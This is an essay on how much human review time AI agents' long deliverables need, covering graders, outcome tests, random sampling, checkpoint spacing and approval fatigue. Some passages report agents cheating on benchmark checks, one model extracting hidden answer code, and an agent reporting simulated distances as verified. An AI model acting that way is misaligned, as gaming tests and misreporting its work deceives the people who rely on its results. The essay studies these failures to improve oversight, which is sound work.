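Voting is a poor way to combine reviews when one person has found a real error. If three engineers each have an independent 60% chance of finding a particular error in the trading program, the chance that at least two find it is 65%, but the chance that at least one does is 94%. If the firm only counts votes to accept or reject, two engineers who missed a serious error can outvote the one who found it.

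The firm can avoid this by asking each reviewer to point to the evidence for a fault and having the others check it. Rosset and colleagues' study suggests that seeing evidence can change reviewers' verdicts. After annotators saw an AI verifier's verdict and reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their outcome judgements, nearly always from success to failure, because the verifier had identified a failure they had missed. Their agreement on outcomes rose from 79.6% to 82.5%, but kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, fell from 0.57 to 0.53 because the additional failure verdicts made chance matches more likely. A firm that tracked only kappa might wrongly conclude that seeing the evidence made reviews worse. The annotators may also have trusted the verifier too readily, so reviewers should record their own verdicts before they see anyone else's.

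### Discussion, rubrics and close calls

Discussion lets graders correct a misreading, which a vote can't do. In TASTE, researchers worked in pairs. Each spent 90 minutes alone scoring the proposals for five prompts, then 60 minutes discussing them with their partner. Baig and colleagues compared each pair's revised scores with the other pair's, so partners persuading each other couldn't by itself raise the measured agreement.

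Discussion raised agreement only for verdicts that researchers held with strong confidence, from 59% to 68%. These were only about a fifth of the comparisons, so the rise could be chance. Across all verdicts, agreement fell from 53% to 49%. Discussion may therefore be better for identifying reliable verdicts than for settling difficult ones. Averaging two researchers' original scores didn't help either, with agreement at 57%.

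If discussing a GDPval deliverable took two-thirds as long as grading it, as in TASTE, two graders who always discussed would spend a combined 363 minutes, more than three graders working alone. Discussing only their disagreements would average about 260 minutes, close to the 250 for calling in a third grader instead. Discussion is better when graders seem to have missed or misread something, and a third opinion is better when one grader is likely to defer to the other. Chen and colleagues similarly limited the time spent by jointly reviewing only the uncertain cases.

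A rubric, or list of criteria, helps when the firm can state what it wants, but it can also introduce mistakes. Rosset and colleagues describe an AI-written rubric for a task that involved finding a concert and songs by its performers. The rubric required ticket information and web links that nobody had asked for, and the agent failed with 5 points out of 9. With those criteria removed, it scored 5 out of 6 and passed. They also found that overlapping criteria can penalise one mistake several times.

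Graders can use good criteria and still disagree on the final verdict. When Rosset and colleagues converted annotators' rubric scores to pass or fail, with a pass mark of 80%, agreement on process was 68.9%, lower than when annotators gave a direct verdict. Small differences near the pass mark were enough to change the result. The *Remote Labor Index* stopped relying on detailed rubrics because a design could meet every criterion and still fall short of professional standards. For the trading program, a rubric could require identical results and a thirtyfold speed-up, and the engineer could judge whether the code is maintainable.

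Using one grader and getting a second opinion only on close calls takes the least time. Suppose the first grader marks 30 of every 100 deliverables as close, and those contain 9 of her 18 mistakes. If the second opinions corrected all 9, about 91% of the verdicts would be right, and grading would average 142 minutes per deliverable. That would be nearly as accurate as using three graders, in less than half the time.

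The saving depends on whether she knows which calls are close. If her mistakes were spread evenly across her verdicts, having a second grader check the same number, 30, could raise accuracy to only about 88%. Before discussion, TASTE researchers with strong confidence agreed with others 59% of the time and those with weak confidence 56%, so confidence barely predicted agreement. A firm should therefore also send some confident verdicts to a second grader.

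A team could start by double-grading a random 15% of its deliverables, the share of traces that Li and colleagues double-graded. This would add about 15% to its review hours. After 50 double-graded deliverables, an agreement rate of 71% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. That is too imprecise to choose between three graders and five, but it would show whether agreement is closer to 50% or 90%. Comparing each pair of written verdicts would also show whether the graders missed different faults or applied different standards.

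## Choosing between an outcome check, a sample and a full reading

Three engineers who each review the trading program for eight hours cost the firm 24 hours, and most of that time goes on reading. Some work needs far less, because someone can test the result directly or judge the whole from a random part. A firm can choose a check by asking three questions about the work:

1. Can someone test the result without reading the work? If so, run the test before anyone starts reading.
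2. Does the test cover everything that matters? If it does, nobody has to read the work. If it doesn't, a reviewer reads for whatever the test leaves out.
3. Where reading is necessary, would the harm come from many errors or from a single one? A random sample can show whether errors are common, but finding a single serious error takes a full reading.

Work whose value is itself a matter of judgement, such as a research plan, also needs a full reading.

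### Results that are easy to confirm

Some results are quick to check even if they were hard to find. Suppose an agent writes a mathematical proof in 17 million lines of Lean. A computer can check every step of a proof in this language, so nobody has to read it. Reading it would take one person about 21 years of full-time work at the 400 lines an hour that SmartBear recommends for code.

The computer shows that the conclusion follows from the definitions, but a person still has to confirm that the file proves the right theorem and that its definitions mean what mathematicians intend. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, says that all zeros of the zeta function have a real part of one half, apart from a known set at the negative even numbers. If the formal statement covered only numbers with a real part above 1, where the function is never zero, the theorem would be trivially true and the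 proof worthless.

A reviewer reads the statement and the definitions behind it, and checks that the proof adds no assumptions. This takes the same time however long the proof is. Liang's argument that effort grows linearly doesn't apply here, because Liang assumes that a person has to inspect the output.

Factoring is even easier to check. An RSA number is the product of two large primes, and anyone who finds the primes can break the encryption that depends on it. If an agent reports two factors, a computer can check them in a fraction of a second by multiplying them. The multiplication confirms only the factors, so if the agent's report also concluded that the same method could break longer keys, someone would have to study the method and what it would cost to run.

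Recomputing an answer can also show where a number came from. Some cryptographic standards are built from a published "seed" number, and people may suspect a backdoor if they don't know how the designers chose it. Suppose an agent traces a 160-bit seed to an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. Anyone can rerun the generator and compare its output with the published seed. Someone who tried a trillion starting points would have about a 1 in 10^36 chance of matching the seed by luck. To judge whether the match rules out a backdoor, a person still has to read an argument about what the designers could have done.

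### Testing weeks of software work

Most software has no check as conclusive as multiplication, but tests can cover a lot of it. The shortest tasks in *SWE-Marathon* are 40 hours long, so reading all 1,300 submissions would take at least 10,400 hours at a review ratio of 0.2. The automatic checks that replace this reading cover only the finished software, not how the agent produced it.

The checks depend on the task. A Java programming tool rebuilt in another language has to match the original on 68,186 comparisons. A scientific computation that an agent has sped up has to give correct results within a time limit. For copies of products such as Slack, an AI agent also operates the interface and scores its design, because ordinary tests can't easily do that. The task's score is the lower of the test result and the agent's score, so a program that passes every other test still fails if its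 interface is bad.

Agents can see some tests while they work, but stricter hidden tests usually decide the score. This makes it harder for an agent to pass by fitting its code to the tests it can see. Hidden tests matter more on large jobs, because another benchmark, SpecBench, found that the gap between agents' results on visible and hidden tests widens as the amount of code grows.

Even so, agents tried to cheat in 13.8% of the runs, and in 10.2% they submitted work that clearly bypassed the checks. The rate varied from 26% of runs for GPT-5.5 to 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. None of the 132 bypasses earned a passing score, but the audit found only cheating that left a trace in the record or set off an alarm. An agent that quietly tuned its program to the tests could have passed unnoticed, and *SWE-Marathon* describes its own rates as lower bounds.

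Cheating can make a test score hard to interpret. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted cheating runs. A firm that relies on tests may therefore also need someone to read suspicious traces, which takes more time as the work gets longer.

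The trading firm can borrow *SWE-Marathon*'s main precautions. The engineer hides a set of trades from the agent and compares the two programs on those. Before using the comparison, she confirms that a correct program passes and an empty one fails. She can also look for loopholes as *SWE-Marathon* did, by asking a second agent to pass without doing the work.

### Code that passes its tests but isn't acceptable

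A program can pass every test and still be unfit for use. In March 2026, METR published the largest study of this so far, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. Four active maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 fixes written by five AI models for issues in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed each fix as they normally would, without being told which came from AI, and either accepted it or asked for changes.

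The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. To allow for inconsistency between reviewers, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so 34% counted as 50% of the human standard. After this adjustment, roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests still weren't good enough to merge. On average, the models' scores were 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with tests.

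Some of the rejected fixes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke different code or failed to solve the problem, although they had passed. The reviewers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, and the agents, unlike human contributors, couldn't respond to comments. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the share of bad fixes may be lower now. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems.

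A model's time horizon also depends on the choice of check. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. Both estimates are rough because SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, but a firm that uses a test-based horizon to decide what to delegate could greatly overestimate how much acceptable work it will get.

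METR's earlier research update suggests the problem may be worse on larger changes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues that had taken maintainers 1.3 hours on average, and 38% of its attempts passed the tests. METR staff reviewed 15 of its submissions and found none they could merge unchanged. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had inadequate documentation and three had formatting or similar faults.

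The original human changes in that study averaged more than 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the SWE-bench sample. But comparing the two rejection rates isn't a fair test of the effect of length. Maintainers in the later study were told to ignore missing tests, and that fault alone would have been enough to reject all four passing submissions in the earlier one.

Staff estimated that the four passing submissions would take an average of 26 minutes each to fix, about a third of the time the original task took. At the same proportion, the firm would spend about 13 hours fixing a 40-hour job after it had passed the tests.

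Tests can also reject good work. In a discussion of coding benchmarks, OpenAI explains that the tests attached to a software change may be too strict because they were written to check one particular solution. METR found only one of 27 issues where the SWE-bench tests had rejected a valid fix, although people had already screened those tests for this fault. A firm that reuses its old tests should have someone check a few rejections.

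Even an incomplete test can save time if the firm runs it first. Suppose agents submit ten versions of the trading program and four fail the comparison. At eight hours per program, the engineer then spends 48 hours reading the other six, instead of up to 80 hours reading all ten. The saving is probably less than 32 hours, since she would have rejected some of the failures quickly.

### The cost of building a test

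Review time should include the time it takes to write a test. If a test takes T hours to write and saves s hours of review on each job, it recovers the time spent on it after T/s jobs. Suppose the comparison of the two trading programs lets the engineer read only for maintainability, which takes three hours instead of eight. If the comparison takes her four hours to write, the firm saves an hour on the first job. If it takes her 20, the firm recovers that time after four jobs.

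Tests take the least human time when something already provides the right answers. The existing tool supplied the answers for the 68,186 comparisons for the Java tool, so nobody had to work them out by hand. The trading firm has the same advantage, since the old program can produce the correct output for any set of trades.

If there is no existing program, someone has to decide what should happen in each case, and the number of cases usually grows with the work. *SWE-Marathon* cites an estimate from 2000 that testing takes up more than half of industrial software budgets. If testing took even half of a new 40-hour job, it would take 20 hours, more than twice as long as the engineer's eight-hour reading. Running an outcome check takes almost the same time however long the task is, but the time needed to build one can grow as fast as the work it replaces.

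*SWE-Marathon* shows how much work goes into tests that agents can't easily cheat. Eleven people wrote the 20 tasks, each with a reference solution and hidden checks. Other reviewers read the logs of trial runs, usually three per task, to separate an agent's mistakes from faults in the task, and a person gave final approval. The benchmark then used each task 65 times. If building one task had taken 130 hours (an invented figure), that would be two hours per run, whereas a firm building a test for a single job would spend all 130 hours on that job.

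A firm can ask an agent to write the tests, but an engineer still has to check at least what they compare and which cases they leave out. If the same agent also wrote the program, it may have misunderstood the request in the same way both times.

### How much a random sample can show

If no test covers what matters, the reviewer can divide the work into units, such as pages, functions or records, and read some of them at random. When a share p of the units contain an error, the chance that a sample of n units includes at least one error is

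1 − (1 − p)^n

With an error in 2% of units, 149 units give a 95% chance. For long work, this number hardly depends on the total length:

| Units in the work | Units with an error | Random units to read |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 129 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 147 |
| 50,000 | 1,000 | 149 |

The time needed to read a sample stays almost constant as the work gets longer, so the growth exponent is close to zero. If the reviewer finds no errors in a sample of 149 units, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 2% of all units have one. This assumes she recognises every error she reads. If she caught only 60% of them, she would need to read 249 units for the same confidence.

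Work can still contain errors when a sample of it has none. At an error rate just under 2%, a document of 5,000 units could have almost 100 errors. A sample also catches only a few of the errors. At a 2% rate, a sample of 149 units would contain about three. Sampling is useful for deciding whether to accept a batch of work or send it back, but it can't replace correcting the whole document.

If the firm cares about the total number of errors and not the rate, the sample has to grow with the work. For D errors in a long document, the share of units to read is 1 − 0.05^(1/D):

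| Errors in the whole work | Share to read for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 5% |

A single fatal error is the worst case, because the reviewer has to read 95% of the work, however long it is. If she recognises 60% of the errors she reads, even a full reading gives her only a 60% chance of catching the fatal one.

Sampling also saves less time on shorter jobs. If a unit takes three minutes to read, the engineer's eight-hour review of the 40-hour trading program covers 160 units. If three of them contain errors, she would have to read about 100 units, which takes five hours, for a 95% chance of finding at least one error. For a 400-hour job with 1,600 units and the same error rate, she would have to read about 151 units, which takes seven and a half hours, compared with 80 hours for a full reading.

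These times may be too low, because a function or page she picks at random often makes sense only with the material around it. If she reads whole chapters or files instead, she spends less time learning the context, but the guarantee is weaker, since errors often occur close together and she may pick chapters or files that have none. Sampling is also a poor way to find contradictions between distant parts.

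When a computer can run the test, checking a million cases takes no more of the engineer's time than checking a thousand. She can generate a million random sets of trades and run both programs on each. If the outputs never differ, she can be 95% confident that fewer than three in a million such sets would produce a difference. This result applies only to trades like the ones she generated, so if a rare event such as a stock split never appears among them, she should add it.

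### Using disagreement to decide what to read

Reports and spreadsheets are harder to test. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that checking a report may mean tracing its claims to sources, recalculating its figures and interpreting requirements spread over several files. A tempting alternative is to have an agent do the job several times and trust whatever the versions agree on.

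To test whether agreement between repeated attempts can replace an outcome check, the researchers compared ten attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at each of several professional tasks in banking, law and consulting. When all ten attempts agreed on a value, it was wrong 34% of the time. When they disagreed, at least one attempt had the right answer in 74% of cases, but the most common answer was right in only 47%. Unanimous agreement therefore can't replace an outcome check, and taking the most common answer doesn't reliably settle disagreements.

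Disagreement is a better guide to what a person should read. In an example from the paper, two versions of a report give a company's revenue as 100 million and a third gives 120 million. A reviewer who opens the sources finds that the first two used a draft and the third used the final accounts. Comparing the versions would not reveal that all three label the amount as dollars when it should be euros, so she would also have to check the currency against the source.

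Zhang and colleagues built an AI checker that settles disputes between versions by consulting the source files and also looks for faults in what all the versions share. The checker used the same model that had produced the work, and it raised average scores by a little over six percentage points compared with a single attempt. A human reviewer could similarly divide her time between disputed claims and a random sample of the rest. She would need the random sample to estimate the error rate among the undisputed claims.

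### Work that needs a full reading

Some deliverables have no correct answer to compare with, such as the AI-designed evaluations in METR's November trial, part of the update by Kinniment and colleagues. A program can confirm that an evaluation runs and produces scores, but it can't easily check whether the scores measure anything a researcher needs to know, so METR's own researchers scored the designs.

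Although they considered none of the designs useful, the best ratings had risen from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to borderline, according to Newsroom America. These findings are consistent if a design can nearly meet METR's standard and still not be one a researcher would choose to use. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

A random sample wouldn't have helped the researchers much. If an evaluation measures the wrong thing, every part may still be done well, and a reader can find the fault only by considering the purpose and the method together. The same applies to a business strategy or the argument of a long report.

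A firm can turn part of such a judgement into a test by collecting verdicts once and reusing them. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, one of which used a dataset of conceptual arguments that already had ratings. With those ratings, a program can score any number of models on how well they judge the arguments. The ratings don't apply to new arguments, so somebody still has to read those. An AI judge can't yet take over that reading, because the November update found that models still fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments.

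Reading everything doesn't guarantee a consistent verdict. *Eight reports, one bar* (Schipper, 2026) describes judging eight reports from a three-day AI safety competition, at 20 to 30 minutes each including written feedback. Schipper read seven of them in one evening, then compared the scores with a script and found that the standard had dropped by three quarters of a level between the first report and the last. More careful reading wouldn't have fixed this. To catch such drift, a firm could have each reviewer score the first deliverable again at the end of a batch, which adds about an eighth to the time for eight reports.

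### Matching the check to the work

Most real jobs need more than one kind of check. For the trading program, the engineer compares outputs on unseen trades, measures the speed and then reads the code only to judge whether her colleagues can maintain it. The table lists the main types of work. Its last column is inferred from how each check works, because hardly anyone has timed the same check on jobs of different lengths.

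| Type of work | Suitable check | How human time grows with task length |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A computer checks the steps, and a person reads the statement and definitions | Constant if the statement stays the same size |
| Factors, recovered seeds and other answers that are easy to confirm | Recompute the answer | Constant |
| Rewrite of an existing program | Compare outputs on unseen inputs, then read for maintainability | Almost constant for the comparison, about linear for the reading |
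| New software | Hidden tests, then review by someone who will maintain it | About linear, because both the tests and the reading grow |
| Many similar records, where a few errors are tolerable | Random sample | Almost constant for a given error rate |
| Report or spreadsheet based on sources | Recalculate the main figures, check disputed claims and sample the rest | Linear in the number of claims that matter |
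| Long work without a test, where one error could be fatal | Full reading, with a second reader if the harm would be large | At least linear |
| Research plan, evaluation design or strategy | Full reading by someone who would use it | At least linear, and faster if all the parts have to fit together |

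## Placing checkpoints in long tasks

Checking only the finished work can come too late to save much time. Suppose the trading agent decides in its first hour that the old program's odd rounding is a bug and removes it. By the time the engineer sees any code, a week of work may depend on that decision. She could instead review the job at checkpoints, which are planned points during the task when a person looks at the work so far.

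A checkpoint can cover the agent's plan, an interim result or a step that nobody can undo. Reading a plan for the trading program might take the engineer 20 minutes, and she could correct the rounding decision before the agent wrote any code. An interim result is a part she can already test, such as the code that loads price data.

Irreversible steps need a checkpoint because of the harm they could do, even if the review saves no time. In *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained web-browsing agents to stop at such steps. If a user asks the agent to book a flight, it fills in the forms and asks for permission before paying. If the user has already given permission and all the details, it pays without stopping. Users can therefore avoid some interruptions by writing a fuller request.

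### When splitting the work reduces reading time

Suppose the engineer reviews a task of length L in pieces of length t. There are L/t pieces, and each takes k + at^b to review, where k is again the time she needs for context. Her total time is

(L/t)(k + at^b) = L(k/t + at^(b−1))

Splitting a job into shorter pieces increases k/t because the reviewer has to pick up the context more often. It also increases the reading term if the growth exponent b is below 1, and leaves that term unchanged if b is 1. With b at 1 and k at half an hour, splitting a job into four pieces adds an hour and a half of review time.

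If b is above 1, shorter pieces reduce the reading term, so there is a best length. Setting the derivative with respect to t to zero gives

t^b = k/(a(b − 1))

With k = 0.5 hours, b = 1.25 and a = 0.1215, the formula matches GDPval's 109 minutes of review for a task of average length. Total review time is then lowest when work is reviewed in pieces of about 9.4 hours. Reviewing a 40-hour task in four 10-hour pieces takes 10.6 hours in total, compared with 12.7 hours for a single review at the end.

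The firm doesn't need to find the best length exactly, since total review time would be 11.3 hours with either two reviews or eight. A reviewer can also check the spacing from her own time log. At the best length, getting oriented takes (b − 1)/b of each review, which is a fifth here. If it takes her half of every review, the checkpoints are probably too close together.

The best spacing between checkpoints doesn't depend on L, so with regular checkpoints total review time grows only in proportion to the task's length, even though b is above 1. For a 160-hour task, sixteen reviews take 43 hours in total, while a single review takes 70.

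But splitting the review may save time only by skipping necessary checks if b is above 1 because the reviewer has to compare parts of the work with each other. In the earlier example of 40 parts that all have to agree, a single review takes 33 hours, while four reviews of 10 parts take 23 hours, plus time for context. The split reviews save ten hours by skipping the 600 one-minute comparisons between parts in different reviews. Those comparisons can be safely skipped only if each checkpoint settles something that makes them unnecessary, such as a data format that all later parts must use. If b is above 1 because long reviews tire the reader, splitting helps without this drawback.

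### Stopping errors before work builds on them

Since no study has established whether b is above 1, the stronger argument for checkpoints is that they catch errors early. How much this helps depends on how often agents go wrong. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest model, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work that the task contains. This chance is called the hazard, and the model gives a success rate of

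S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

where t is the task length and h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive element. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord's explanation is that a long task is a chain of smaller ones, and failing any of them fails the whole.

An agent succeeds with probability p on tasks of length h × ln(p)/ln(0.5), where h is its horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This length is 0.32 horizons for 80% success, about a seventh of a horizon for 90%, and about a seventieth for 99%.

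Liang turns the same reasoning into a rule for placing checkpoints. If each step succeeds with probability p and the person wants each segment to succeed with probability R, she should check every

log(R)/log(p)

steps, rounded down. For a target of 80%, this means every 4 steps if each step is 95% reliable, every 22 at 99% and every 223 at 99.9%. Without any checks, an agent with 99% reliable steps would complete a 100-step task only 37% of the time.

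For a fixed reliability, the number of checkpoints grows in proportion to the task's length. Under the formula, cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the interval between checkpoints about ten times longer. This is more hopeful than Liang's statement that checkpoints become less frequent only logarithmically as agents improve. If the tasks a firm delegates lengthen no faster than its agents' horizons, the number of checkpoints per task needn't rise.

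In Ord's terms, 80% reliability requires a check every 0.32 horizons, so a task as long as the horizon needs about three segments. The engineer checks every 13 hours with a 40-hour horizon and every 129 hours with a 400-hour horizon. A 400-hour task in the second case still has about three segments, but each review covers ten times as much work.

Checking alone doesn't raise the success rate. If three segments each succeed 80% of the time, all three succeed only about half the time, unless the reviewer notices each failure and the agent fixes it. The table assumes that the reviewer notices every failure and the agent then redoes the failed segment with the same chance of success as before. The task and the horizon are both 40 hours, and each cell gives total review hours. For b = 1, a is 0.2.

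| Pieces | b = 1.25, nothing fails | b = 1.25, failures redone | b = 1, nothing fails | b = 1, failures redone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.7 | 25.4 | 8.5 | 17.0 |
| 2 | 11.3 | 15.9 | 9.0 | 12.7 |
| 4 | 10.6 | 12.7 | 10.0 | 11.9 |
| 8 | 11.3 | 12.3 | 12.0 | 13.1 |

Early checks can therefore save human time even when b is 1. The engineer expects to read two complete versions of the program if she reviews it only at the end, but with four checkpoints she usually rereads at most one piece.

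The assumption about redoing work is optimistic, because agents fail some tasks every time, as GPT-5 did in METR's tests. Having the agent retry a piece like that would only add reviews. An early checkpoint would still help, because the engineer would learn sooner that a person has to do that part.

### Whether the hazard is constant

Ord's model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the ratio was 0.25, from horizons of 15 and 59 minutes. For GPT-5 it was 0.18, based on the 80% horizon of 25 minutes that tdo (2025) quotes from METR in *tdko's Shortform*. If segments behave like separate tasks of the same length, a task as long as GPT-5's 50% horizon would need five or six segments to give the agent an 80% chance of success on each, instead of the three that Ord's model implies.

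Measurement error might explain the whole gap. Correcting for errors in human times might lower frontier 50% horizons by the 30% mentioned earlier, and METR says it could also raise 80% horizons by about 20%. Together, these changes would bring GPT-5's ratio to 0.31, almost exactly Ord's prediction, but either change could be zero.

Hamilton (2026) tested a model that lets the hazard change during a task by replacing t/h in Ord's formula with (t/h)^c. The shape parameter c is 1 for a constant hazard, below 1 for a falling one and above 1 for a rising one. Hamilton estimated c at between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading AI models and about 0.37 for people, which suggested that both become less likely to fail once they get through the start of a task. Ord accepted this in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

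*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that success rates alone can't show that the hazard falls during a task. Suppose every task has a constant hazard, but some tasks are harder than others of the same length. Most failures at short lengths then come from the hard tasks, and most successes at long lengths come from the easy ones. As a result, the combined curve looks like a falling hazard, even though the hazard is constant within each task.

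Zhao therefore used repeated runs of the same task. Under a constant hazard, succeeding twice at a task is as likely as succeeding once at a task twice as long. If the hazard rises during a task, succeeding twice at the shorter task is more likely, because the longer task has a higher risk of failure in its second half. METR's data showed no sign of a falling hazard for any model. In the older release, the results for all five frontier models suggested a rising hazard.

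The evidence for a rising hazard is weaker in the newer release. Nine of ten frontier models showed it in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. The method also assumes that a one-hour task is like the first hour of a longer one. If longer tasks are harder per hour, the data would also look like a rising hazard. Running agents on the same task cut off at several points could show whether the hazard itself rises.

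The shape affects where checkpoints should go more than how many the firm needs. For a 40-hour task and a 40-hour horizon, these are the times, in hours of task length, at which an 80% target calls for a check:

| Hazard | c | First check | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.6 | 6 | 19 | 38 |
| Constant | 1 | 13 | 26 | 39 |
| Rising | 2 | 23 | 32 | 39 |

The third check nearly coincides with the final review in every row. The calculation assumes that, after each check, the hazard continues from its level before the check. But if the agent starts each piece from a short summary, it may face the early risks of a new task again.

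For stricter targets, the uncertainty is too large to plan around. To make the first segment 99% reliable, the engineer would have to check after 35 minutes if the hazard is constant, but after 2 minutes if c is 0.6.

*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats task length as a difficulty rating, like a chess player's rating, instead of modeling the task as a chain of steps. The agent succeeds if its ability is high enough. If the trading program's success depends on one hard idea, splitting the other 39 hours into reliable segments won't help much. The engineer should then check the part that depends on that idea first, wherever it comes in the schedule.

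### Evidence that agents ignore

A checkpoint is useful only if a reviewer can see the error at that point. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) examined this in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. All but seven came from Who&When, the dataset in which experts had marked the decisive error in each log. The AI model Claude read the whole trace of each run and recorded where the earliest relevant error entered, what happened to it and what might have stopped it.

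In 68 runs (72%), the trace contained evidence of the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 (88%), an agent had this evidence but didn't act on it. Usually the agent never mentioned the evidence, but sometimes it acknowledged the problem and carried on. One agent that was supposed to verify the distances to some gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

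The median error in the Who&When runs also came early, 18% of the way through. That would be about seven hours into the 40-hour trading job if progress through a run matches progress through the task. This favours an early checkpoint, but it isn't evidence that the hazard falls as a task goes on, because a constant hazard would produce the same median if the tasks were about five times as long as the agents' horizons.

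Wang and colleagues estimate that letting the agent return to an earlier saved version would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would have repeated it. In 13 runs, the error occurred before the work began, mostly because a managing agent passed on a garbled version of the task. A reviewer could have caught that by comparing the agent's description of the task with the original request.

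These percentages are rough. No person checked a sample of Claude's labels, although in 59% of the Who&When runs Claude placed the start of the error within one step of the experts' decisive error. Some disagreement was inevitable because the experts were looking for something slightly different. Many runs were also short, with a median of nine steps in the larger group, and about 16 ended when a content filter stopped the agent and the surrounding software printed its own answer.

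The study also included only failed runs. Successful runs may contain plenty of evidence that seems to contradict the agent, and a reviewer who followed up all of it would lose time on false alarms. Wang and colleagues didn't rerun any agent with a checkpoint in place, so their estimates of what would have worked are judgements based on the logs.

### How people supervise agents

Most coding agents have asked for approval far more often than any of these calculations would justify. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests to run a command or take a similar action, but reject 39% of the plans it presents. People seem to engage more with plans, though plans may also need changing more often than single commands do.

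Anthropic tested the quality of these approvals with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the ordinary requests. Overall, 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

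The testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake couldn't damage anything they cared about, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was making the classifier the default. But the decline over a session fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, where people stop paying attention to what they approve. A firm that counted every approval as a checkpoint would greatly overestimate how closely it was supervising the AI.

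*The Decoder's AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to have stopped approving each action and instead stepped in when something looked wrong.

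A firm can combine planned checkpoints with ones triggered by events. Claude Code's automatic mode returns to asking the user if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The trading agent could similarly stop whenever its output differs from the old program's. But triggers can't replace planned reviews. In Wang and colleagues' failed runs, an agent or tool flagged a problem only 31% of the time, and no response fully removed the error.

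Interruptions can also slow work. Anthropic reports that business customers who use automatic mode submit about 25% more code changes than those who don't. Some of that difference may come from which customers choose to use it, and more changes don't necessarily mean more useful work. The figure also reflects approvals of single actions, so it doesn't measure how much three or four planned reviews would slow work.

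The engineer can account for interruptions by adding the time she loses to them to k. If each checkpoint also disrupts 20 minutes of her work (an invented figure), k rises from 30 to 50 minutes and the best piece length rises from 9.4 hours to about 14. The agent may lose time too. If it reaches a checkpoint at seven in the evening and waits for her until nine the next morning, the firm loses 14 hours of running time. The firm can let the agent continue overnight on parts that don't depend on her answer, but any irreversible step should wait.

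## Projecting review hours as task lengths keep doubling

An eight-hour review of the trading program fits into one working day. The frontier time horizon has recently doubled about every 3.6 months. If the firm's jobs lengthen at that rate, its 40-hour jobs will become 400-hour jobs in about a year. The growth exponent b mainly determines how much longer the engineer's reviews will become. Nobody has measured b for this kind of work, so the projection uses three values. A firm can replace all the numbers here with its own.

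### From one timed review to a forecast

The projection starts from a task length and a review time for the same work. GDPval's averages are 6.73 and 1.82 hours. If k is half an hour, reading took the other 1.32 hours, and reviewing a task of length L takes

R = 0.5 + 1.32 × (L/6.73)^b

A 40-hour job is 5.94 times as long as the average GDPval task. With b at 1, reading it takes 1.32 × 5.94 = 7.8 hours, and the whole review takes 8.3. (The earlier figure of 10.8 hours scaled up the context time as well.)

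After m months, the task length is L = 40 × 2^(m/D), where D is the doubling time in months. With D at 3.6, L reaches about 400 hours after a year.

| Growth exponent | Review of a 40-hour task | Review of a 400-hour task | Review ratio at 40 hours | Review ratio at 400 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.7 hours | 10.7 hours | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 8.3 hours | 79 hours | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 1.25 | 12.7 hours | 218 hours | 0.32 | 0.55 |

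A year from now, one review could take the engineer a day and a half, two weeks or more than five weeks, depending on the exponent b. On tasks this long k hardly matters, so review time doubles every D/b months, which is 7.2 months for an exponent of 0.5, 3.6 for 1 and 2.9 for 1.25. With the highest exponent, once jobs reached about 4,600 hours, reviewing one would take as long as doing it. At this pace, jobs would reach that length in just over two years.

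These are scenarios rather than forecasts. A 400-hour task is about 60 times as long as the average task used for the anchor, and the formula assumes that the engineer finds the same share of errors at every length. She could also avoid some of the growth by reviewing the 400-hour job in pieces of about 9.4 hours, which would take 106 hours instead of 218 with b at 1.25, if she could safely skip comparing the pieces with each other.

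### Adding failed attempts and extra graders

If an agent succeeds with probability w, the firm reviews an average of 1/w deliverables for each one it accepts. For tasks as long as the agent's 50% horizon, that average is two. If the horizon grows as fast as the tasks, the extra review doubles the review hours at every task length but doesn't change how fast they grow.

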